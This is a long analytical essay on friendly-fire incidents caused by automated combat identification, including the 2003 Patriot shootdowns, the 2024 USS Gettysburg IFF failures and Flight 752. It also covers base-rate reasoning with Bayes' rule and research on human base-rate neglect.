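On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The other Patriot crew had mistaken a friendly jet for this kind of missile the day before.

The Defense Science Board attributed the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile site. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Coyle said the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking him, but perhaps not whose it was. A warning receiver can report a threatening signal without identifying whose radar it is, so the pilot faced much the same problem as the crews on the ground.

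The pilot may also have had reason to fear a Patriot. The air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, described how allied aircrews reacted when a Patriot radar locked on to them. They dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the airborne controllers to have the lock broken.

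Robert Riggs, a television reporter with the battery that the F-16 hit, had already seen its screens show incoming ballistic missiles that were sometimes not there. The operators wondered whether each target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination", according to his account, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database. Some crews therefore knew about false missile tracks more than a week before such a track contributed to a death.

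### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still detect and classify a missile, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, this created a third mode that the designers had not provided.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s from near Karbala back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Hawley, a Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who was overseeing the batteries from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically,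 and only the launchers' standby setting was preventing a launch. When the order removed that setting, the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a version of the Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. Near the expected meeting point, a PAC-3 switches on its own radar seeker to find the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker picked up White's jet, which happened to be close by. Hawley has never believed the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

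Other accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary, in which a first battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet, also mistook it for a missile and decided that the battery was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The Brookings article cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, according to which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without examining the evidence himself.

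Central Command's version may be consistent with Hawley's. Hawley writes that the order to make the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire, so a short official summary could easily have recorded it as one. The naval study is harder to reconcile with these accounts, because a battery firing automatically does not need an operator's approval. Hawley's explanation is the most detailed, and he had read the classified inquiry reports. But he published it fourteen years after the incident, and his 2007 paper had simply described the jet as misclassified. The Defense Science Board, which was still hearing new assessments of the incident in March 2004, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in such cases.

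If interference did create the track, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars of the same design working near each other can suffer from the same interference. The second battery would then have repeated the error of the first, much as the wingman over Iraq in 1994 appeared to confirm his leader's identification.

After White's death the Air Force, which controlled air defence, took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so this nearly withdrew the system from the war. Patriot units did not fire again, and by luck no more Iraqi missiles came.

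### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, and two of them, or 18 percent, were fratricides. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the Iraqi missiles killed any coalition personnel or did any damage. The count excludes the F-16 incident because the Patriot did not fire.

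The 18 percent figure is the share of the 11 engagements that were aimed at the wrong object. The risk to an individual aircraft was small, since the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If each had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 percent to 52 percent. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for another war, though it summarizes what happened in Iraq well.

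### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory what had led to the 2003 misidentifications. He worried that operators had trusted the automation too much and had not taken in what was on their screens. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people and watching crews train. The team looked for the decisions, some of them decades old, that had left crews likely to fail, because Vane did not want another minute-by-minute reconstruction.

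Hawley starts with what he calls undisciplined automation, in which Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Later upgrades made the system more automatic and gradually turned operators into supervisors, but the Army kept designing, testing and training as if operators still ran the system by hand.

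The Army also knew from a series of operational tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training and written procedures did not mention it. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could, and operators were unlikely to watch for an error they had never heard of. Hawley writes that the Army let its crews keep believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

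The culture of Patriot units made that belief harder to question. After 1991, they stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The Army also put inexperienced people in key crew positions. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and evaluators passed crews for performing the routines well. Such drills taught crews to respond quickly and correctly to a missile symbol but gave them no practice in deciding that the symbol was wrong. The board concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a deadly weapon.

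Hawley argues that these conditions had made automation bias likely by the time the war began. British investigators described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. This does not contradict the Army board, because the Army standard that the crew had met did not cover false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq.

Hawley's team reached this explanation by working backwards from two known failures, which makes it easy to find causes. The same culture and training were also present in nine engagements of real missiles. Hawley had a personal stake too, since he had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. He recalls that a technical specialist from the Army's investigation later told him his old paper had predicted everything that happened. That paper was unpublished, and the version he and his colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 shootdowns,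 so readers cannot use it to check what he had foreseen. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error such a system will produce, not how many there will be or when.

Two other findings strengthen his case. The Defense Science Board's task force, which finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software in conditions that did not suit it. The two groups drew on some of the same investigations but reached this conclusion separately. The Army later tested new Patriot software intended to correct many of the faults found in Iraq. Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, and Hawley's team had already seen that the crews' training was going badly. The new software alone had not solved the problem, but the test could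 not separate the effects of poor training from those of any remaining software faults.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases including the Patriot shootdowns, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers don't try it until major changes are too expensive. The study quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

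In 1991, as in 2003, people knew about a weakness in Patriot but had not got a remedy to its crews, though the earlier failure was a missed threat rather than a false hostile. That February, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran caused a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to miss a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction but had not rushed it out because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

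*Machine Failing* offers its theory as an alternative to "normal accidents", the idea that complex systems will inevitably fail through interactions nobody foresaw. Hawley applies that idea to Patriot, although he also criticises the Army's purchasing methods. The theory in *Machine Failing* fits the misclassification, since tests had revealed the problem and earlier trials with soldiers might have led to a fix. The launch on 2 April looks much more like a normal accident. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement only days earlier, so no contractor could have tested how it would interact with automatic mode.

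### Should the tactical director have stopped the missile?

In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement. The board held that after the launch he had enough evidence to see that something was wrong.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Their commanders had encouraged it, and most people in the Patriot community shared the crews' faith in the system.

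That defence suits the crew that shot down the Tornado better than it suits the tactical director. The crew saw a threat symbol and responded as they had been trained to. The director gave an order that had the opposite effect from the one he intended, because he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The stronger argument in his favour is that an order that sounds like preparation should not be able to launch a missile, and this one could only because of an arrangement his superiors had improvised.

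The board made a narrower case than Hawley's reply suggests. It blamed the director for failing to stop the missile after launch, which Patriot allowed an operator to do. He would have had to notice a launch he had not intended, realise that the track was false and give the order to abort while the missile was in flight. Whether that was reasonable depends on what his screen showed and how many seconds he had. Hawley does not give either, and the inquiry reports he read are classified. Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", which suggests that the Army did not follow the board's recommendation. White's father, a former combat pilot, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

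### Classifier, modes and organisation

The table separates the faults by where they lay, following Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Criteria loose enough to include a descending jet | Interference accepted as a ballistic missile |
| Mode design | No fault established, since the crew chose to fire | Making a launcher ready fired a missile with no further approval |
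| Organisation | No direct link to headquarters; no training on false alarms | Improvised standby rule; director unaware of the mode, or forgot it |

A better mode design would probably have saved White but not the Tornado's crew. If the computer had asked for approval before firing on 2 April, the tactical director, who only wanted to prepare, could have refused. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire. They had learned to trust the system's label, so requiring their approval added little protection. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever its mode.

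Better classification might have prevented the deaths and the launches, but the two errors needed different corrections. The system labeled a real aircraft, the Tornado, as a missile, and tighter criteria could have excluded it. The track on 2 April matched no real object, so the software would have had to reject the radar's report before trying to classify the type of missile.

The classifier's mistakes also weakened later safeguards, because the rules and operating modes depended on its label. Patriot crews had no general permission to attack aircraft, and the batteries that fired on 2 April were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. According to the Brookings article, the Army's later air and missile defence manual similarly requires crews to engage aircraft manually, though they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The manual-engagement rule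 protects a friendly jet only if the software has recognised it as an aircraft.

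## What happens when an identification system fails and the crew does not know it?

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew thought the jets were cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected moments before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea.

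In 2003, the Patriot's computer showed its crews missiles that did not exist. The *Gettysburg*'s equipment instead contributed by failing to show that the jets were friendly. The people on watch did not know about the fault, so they took the missing information as a sign of an enemy. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable.

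### Two jets on approach

The *Truman* had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to help protect shipping from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December its jets struck Houthi positions for the first time, and the Houthis fired back with missiles and drones sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew had expected. The carrier's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

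*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) uses the redacted investigation to describe the approach of the lead jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. When the cruiser fired its first missile, the jet was flying at 300 knots, descending through 2,000 feet, and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The other jet was five miles behind at 5,000 feet. A cruise missile attacking the carrier would also fly towards it and might also be descending, so the jets' paths alone were not enough to identify them.

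The *Gettysburg* commanded the group's air and missile defence. According to Shukla's timeline, the ship detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and fired at the first about a minute later, which the crew regarded as self-defence. Seck puts the first shot at 23:25. The ship fired a second missile about 40 seconds after the first. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

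On the carrier, the group's legal adviser noticed at 23:25 that a supposed missile now had a friendly symbol. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Seck.

### What the watch team did not know

The *Gettysburg*'s IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* listed several kinds of fault, including screens that did not display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. Shukla cites a logbook that recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the incident, although the design specification allowed none. The system failed and needed resetting five times in the last five hours before the incident. Nobody reported these failures to the strike group's commanders,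 whose standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF.

Several of the crew told investigators that the IFF often went wrong, but those on duty at the time of the shots did not know that it was malfunctioning then. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this to a shift change in the operations room while the jets were returning.

An intermittent fault is easier to miss than a complete breakdown. Each reset restores the equipment, and a crew that resets it several times a night may stop seeing a failure as unusual. The late hour may also have hidden the problem, because most of the carrier's aircraft had already landed. With more friendly aircraft in the air, an operator might have noticed that they had all stopped replying at once.

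The crew had other ways to recognise the jets. The table, compiled from the accounts by TWZ, Shukla and Seck, shows how many of those ways were impaired.

| Source of identity | What it should have provided | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | An encrypted friendly reply | Five failures and resets in five hours |
| Link 16, a radio data link | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00, with frequent losses in previous days |
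| Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that pools radar data | A shared track from several radars | Known faults; IFF replies did not always match its tracks |
| The cruiser's own radar | An unbroken track of each jet | Coverage reduced for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| A radar aircraft overhead | A second view of the same airspace | Problems with its radar |

The crew also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, when fighters, tankers and the radar aircraft were still flying. That belief implied that any aircraft flying towards the carrier was not friendly. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing for the evening's strikes, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters. The captain told investigators that he was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships.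 His cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

### Why silence looks like an enemy

Even when a friendly aircraft's transponder replies correctly, the ship's equipment may fail to display the reply. An operator who thinks the equipment is working will take the missing reply as stronger evidence of an enemy than it is.

Some invented figures show how large the mistake can be. Suppose that 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft reply when the ship's IFF is working, and that enemy missiles never do. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an enemy is than a friend to give no reply.

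| Ship's IFF | Friends that seem silent | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 in 100 | 50 |
| Out of action a tenth of the time, unnoticed | About 12 in 100 | About 8 |
| Out of action | 100 in 100 | 1 |

When the IFF is not working, the lack of a reply is not evidence of whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. A crew unaware of the fault will still treat it as evidence that favours an enemy by 50 to 1. The middle row applies to a crew that knows the system often fails but cannot tell whether it is failing now. If the *Gettysburg*'s operators had known about the ship's recent record of IFF failures, they could at least have given the lack of a reply less weight.

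The group's orders made a missing identification reply even more dangerous. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the incident in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, the group was at its highest level of air warning, under which ships had to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly". A jet whose reply did not reach the screen was therefore a target unless someone recognised it another way.

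Eyer also describes a safeguard that shared this weakness. Before launching a missile, the ship's weapon system automatically sends an IFF query to the target and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If a fault keeps a friendly jet's reply from getting through, the system does not block the launch. Blocking launches unless the IFF was confirmed to be working would be safer for friendly jets, but it would also leave the ship unable to fire at real missiles whenever the IFF broke down.

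Unreliable IFF was an old problem. In its 2005 study of Patriot, the Defense Science Board concluded that Mode 4, the encrypted mode then in use, had performed very poorly in the Iraq war. The Board thought this should have surprised nobody, because training exercises had shown some of the same problems, and it was puzzled that the weakness had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile while Mode 4 was performing poorly overall. By 2024 the Navy's ships and jets all carried the newer Mode 5 and Link 16, but the *Gettysburg*'s operators still read a missing reply in much the same way.

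### Checks that fail together

Pieces of equipment, like the observers on the *Vincennes*, are a good check on each other only if they fail independently.

Suppose two checks each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose half of each check's failures have a shared cause, such as a fault in a program both depend on. That cause makes both checks fail 1 time in 200. Their other failures coincide only about 1 time in 40,000, so both checks fail together about 1 time in 200 overall, roughly fifty times as often as a crew would expect if it assumed the failures were independent.

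A third check with the same weakness would add almost no protection. Three independent checks would all fail together 1 time in a million, but if the checks share a fault, it would still disable all three 1 time in 200. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

According to Eyer, three kinds of message were getting stuck in the same part of the Aegis software: Mode 5 replies, the jets' own position reports over Link 16, and reports from the electronic-warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar signals. He wrote that one of those operators had recognised the jet but reported it by pressing a button rather than speaking, and that the message never got through. To the people deciding whether to fire, it would have looked as if three separate sources had sent nothing.

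Later evidence supports part of this. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF software problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy has since paid to correct it. Business Insider, which read the investigation before its release, reported that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the *Gettysburg* work with other units. The problems affected identification, track reporting and weapons coordination. Neither account confirms that the three kinds of message got stuck in one program that night.

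IFF, Link 16 and the pooled radar network could have all failed at once by chance, without a shared software fault. The *Gettysburg*'s systems were failing far more often than 1 time in 100. If each of the three had been down a fifth of the time, independently, all three would have been down together 1 time in 125, or about eleven minutes a day. Nobody in command seems to have made this calculation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

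The helicopter landing may have removed another check. A cruiser shuts down much of its radar while a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the helicopter. Eyer reports that at least one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the shutdown. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. If he is right, the crew lost the earlier identification because it was attached to a track that had disappeared.

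The watch team's false belief that IFF and Link 16 were both working was also a shared cause of error. Operators who believe this will misread a blank result from either system, even if the two faults are unrelated. If the handover had mentioned the faults, the team would have had less reason to trust either blank result.

Eyer concluded that the night's combination of faults had made the engagement inevitable. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators disagreed, finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it and that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the engagement to too little joint training,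 poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up until someone listens, and does not mention the equipment.

The investigators have the stronger argument, though the summary leaves out too much. The carrier's controllers were in voice contact with the lead jet, which did not depend on the cruiser's faulty software. Eyer himself says that someone on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not persist.

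The voice check also had a weakness, because the group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. When the *Gettysburg* announced on the radio that it was engaging the first track, it could take silence as consent. The crew therefore relied on, and misread, silence from both the jet and the carrier.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. A Guards commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile.

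Iran's Civil Aviation Organization attributed the mistake to a chain of failures that began when the crew did not correctly realign the radar with north after the unit moved. Nobody noticed the resulting error of 107 degrees. The operator detected the airliner and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired, although the rules forbade him to fire if he could not reach the centre.

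A radar with this fault measures distance, height and speed correctly but shows everything in the wrong direction. An airliner that had left the airport and was flying north-west would appear to be flying north-east, towards Tehran. The error therefore hid one of the best clues to the aircraft's identity, that it had come from the airport. The radar would still have shown that the aircraft was climbing, which is normal for an airliner after take-off but unusual for an attacking missile.

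The communication failure cut the operator off from the coordination centre, whose staff were the most likely to notice the mistake because they could have compared his report with other information about air traffic. Iran's rules required an operator who heard nothing to hold fire, whereas the US Navy's command by negation allows a subordinate to act unless a superior objects. Iran's rule was safer, but it depended on a frightened operator obeying it while he believed that a missile was coming.

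The misalignment and the failed message are the official findings of Iran, whose forces fired the missiles, and outsiders have had little chance to test them. Canada, which lost 55 citizens on the flight, complained that Iran's final report in 2021 did not give the evidence behind them.

### The American jets lost in 2026

Friendly fire has destroyed other American jets since the *Gettysburg* incident. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the US war with Iran. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses. Sources quoted in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) said Kuwaiti forces were responsible.

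That establishes the kind of loss but not its cause. If Kuwaiti forces did fire, investigators would need to find out whether they could send the American jets an encrypted query, and whether the two countries were sharing tracks over their data links. A missing reply would mean little if the shooter did not have the right equipment or the current key.

The latest case is even less settled. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. Two days later, US Central Command said that it had preliminarily attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

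Before that announcement, the New York Times had reported that military investigators' leading theory was that a second F-16 had shot the jet down, though they also considered an Iranian missile. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) relays that report and adds that Iran's military also blamed American misidentification. Central Command's statement supports the friendly-fire theory but does not identify the type of aircraft responsible.

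"Incorrect targeting" could describe two different failures. The other pilot may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian drone or missile, or may have aimed at a real threat with a weapon that then locked on to the F-16, much as a Patriot interceptor's seeker locked on to Lieutenant White's jet in 2003. Better identification in the cockpit could prevent the first failure but not necessarily the second. Central Command's full investigation is continuing.

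## How often is a "hostile" classification right when almost everything is friendly?

Positive predictive value is the share of "hostile" classifications that are correct. It depends on how well a system separates friends from enemies and on the base rate of hostile objects. If enemies are rare enough, a system that correctly clears 99 percent of friendly aircraft can still be wrong about nearly everything it calls hostile.

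### Bayes' rule in a crowded sky

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Applied to a "hostile" label, it gives:

positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + friendly share × false-hostile rate)

The hit rate is the share of hostile objects that the system calls hostile, and the false-hostile rate is the share of friendly objects that it calls hostile. The formula for how often a "hostile" classification is right divides the number of correct "hostile" classifications by the total number of "hostile" classifications.

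The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in Iraq in 2003, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. The table is for a hypothetical system that identifies all nine missiles as hostile.

| False-hostile rate per sortie | Friendly flights called hostile | Missiles called hostile | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
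| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

The calculation is easier with odds. The new odds that an object is hostile equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. In this example the odds start at 9 to 41,000. To be 99 percent sure that an object is a missile, a crew needs evidence about 450,000 times more likely to come from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. Hardly any single sensor could supply that. Three independent sources could if each had a likelihood ratio of about 77, because the ratios of independent sources multiply. They don't multiply if the sources share a fault, as some of the *Gettysburg*'s may have.

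These figures are only an illustration. Many sorties never came within range of a Patriot radar, while others were detected repeatedly by several batteries. The Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft "in the millions", which creates far more opportunities for a small error rate to cause harm. At one false hostile per 10,000 sightings, two million sightings would produce 200 false hostiles. However, repeated sightings of the same jet are not independent, so the true number would be hard to predict.

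Nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements were against real missiles. The labels were probably right less often than that, because crews also saw false missile tracks that they did not fire at.

### When is a shot worth the risk?

A low predictive value does not by itself mean that a crew should hold fire. That depends on what each mistake would cost. If the crew fires, the expected cost is the probability that the object is friendly times the cost of a false engagement. If it holds fire, the expected cost is the probability that the object is hostile times the cost of a missed threat. Firing is the better choice when holding fire has the higher expected cost, which leads to this rule:

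engage when the likelihood ratio exceeds (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a missed threat) × (odds that the object is friendly)

With the Iraqi figures, the odds before the crew considers the evidence are about 4,600 to 1 that an object is a friendly aircraft rather than a missile. If missing a missile and shooting down a friendly aircraft are equally bad, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 4,600 to justify firing, at which point the two possibilities are equally likely. If missing a missile is ten times as bad, perhaps because it may carry a chemical warhead towards a crowded base, the required ratio falls to about 460. The rule then justifies firing at anything with more than a 9 percent chance of being a missile, including an object whose "hostile" label is right 18 percent of the time.

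Few commanders would accept that conclusion openly, and the rule leaves out much that matters to them. It assumes that a shot stops the threat and that waiting gains nothing. It also requires someone to decide how much weight to give a pilot's life relative to the lives of people under attack. But any firing threshold implies such a weighting, even if nobody has written it down.

The same rule applies to milder actions. Radioing a friendly aircraft does almost no harm, so a crew needs very little evidence to make the call. They need slightly more to turn the ship and bring its weapons to bear. A crew can therefore respond early to a weak suspicion while still requiring strong evidence before firing.

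### USS *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) supplied a redacted copy of the report in response to a records request. The *Stark*'s crew had known about the jet for about an hour and had tracked it on their own radar for eleven minutes. The officer in charge of the operations room assumed that it would fly past harmlessly. At 21:03 an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait." The jet turned towards the ship two minutes later, but he did not notice until about 21:07, when it was launching its first missile.

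The crew's assumption had some basis. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. If all those missions had been equally dangerous to American ships, no attacks in 330 missions would still be consistent with a risk of up to about 1 percent per mission. Most of the missions probably came nowhere near an American ship, so the record was less reassuring than it looked.

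It also measured the wrong risk. Sharp found that the ship's briefing had described a deliberate attack on a US warship as unlikely but an indiscriminate one as a significant danger. Iraqi officers told American investigators that the pilot had relied on radar alone in the dark and learned only the next day that he had hit a US ship, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The investigators did not interview him. If the account is true, he did not know the *Stark* was American when he fired, so the better guide to the danger was the record for ships of every kind, which was about one ship hit for every eight missions.

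Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the US destroyer *Coontz*. The *Coontz*'s crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, which decoys incoming missiles. The jet never turned towards the *Coontz*, so we can't conclude from this that the same steps would have saved the *Stark*. But they took little effort and would have given the *Stark* some chance of defending itself. A radio call alone might have failed, since the Iraqi pilot reportedly did not hear the two warnings the *Stark* eventually sent.

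Because attacks were rare, one of the ship's alarms had also become useless. The operator of the equipment that detects missile radars had switched off its audible warning because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. Nobody had attacked the *Stark* before, so any earlier warning of an attack must have been false. It is unclear whether the equipment detected the Exocets that night.

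Requiring more evidence before firing would have protected friendly aircraft from the *Stark*, but also made the ship easier to hit. The Navy changed its rules of engagement after the attack on the *Stark*. When the *Vincennes* encountered Flight 655 the following year, its crew feared waiting too long, partly because they remembered that attack.

### Do people ignore base rates?

Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people combine a base rate with evidence about a particular case. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people read short personal descriptions and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some participants were told that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belonged to an engineer should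 have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition, but participants in both conditions gave essentially the same answers. This error is called base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its evidence while ignoring how common or rare each possibility is.

A problem about taxis is closer to combat identification. In a city where 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue, a witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The probability that the cab was blue is 41 percent, because in every 100 such accidents the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green ones for blue. Most people answer 80 percent, according to *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?*.

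People who answer 80 percent confuse the witness's accuracy with the probability that the report is true. An operator who knows that the computer recognises nearly every missile makes the same mistake by concluding that any object it classifies as a missile is almost certainly one.

Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had overstated how much people neglect base rates. He found that people almost always used base rates to some degree, and more so when they had learned them through experience. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) also linked people's use of base rates in *Presentation and Content* to how they represented the problem, including whether they understood each case as a random draw from the group.

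A small experiment from 1988, reported in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (2025), supports them. Forty-eight people at the University of Konstanz solved problems with the same arithmetic but different stories. Their average answers were between 38 and 44 percent when the problem concerned coloured balls drawn from urns, close to the correct average of 38. The averages rose to between 60 and 77 percent when the problem concerned taxis and a single witness. The same people could therefore use a base rate in one setting and largely disregard it in another.

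People also differ in how much they neglect the base rate, which average results don't show. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of base rates and error rates than earlier studies had. The neglect persisted across that range, but participants split into a group that almost entirely ignored the base rate and a group that almost entirely accounted for it. Two officers on the same watch could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same label.

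People are better at working out how often an alarm is right when they are given natural frequencies, which are plain counts such as "9 of these 50 alarms were missiles". The improvement is smaller than advocates of this wording once hoped. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which counts raised the share of correct answers from 4 to 24 percent.

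Both sides of the dispute have good evidence, and their findings are compatible. People often underuse a base rate they have only read about, especially when credible evidence, such as a "hostile" symbol on a screen, contradicts it. But an air defence crew that watches harmless aircraft every day also learns the base rate from experience, and can then give it too much weight.

### Missing what is rare

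In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects and report whether it is there. They miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent as the share of trials containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

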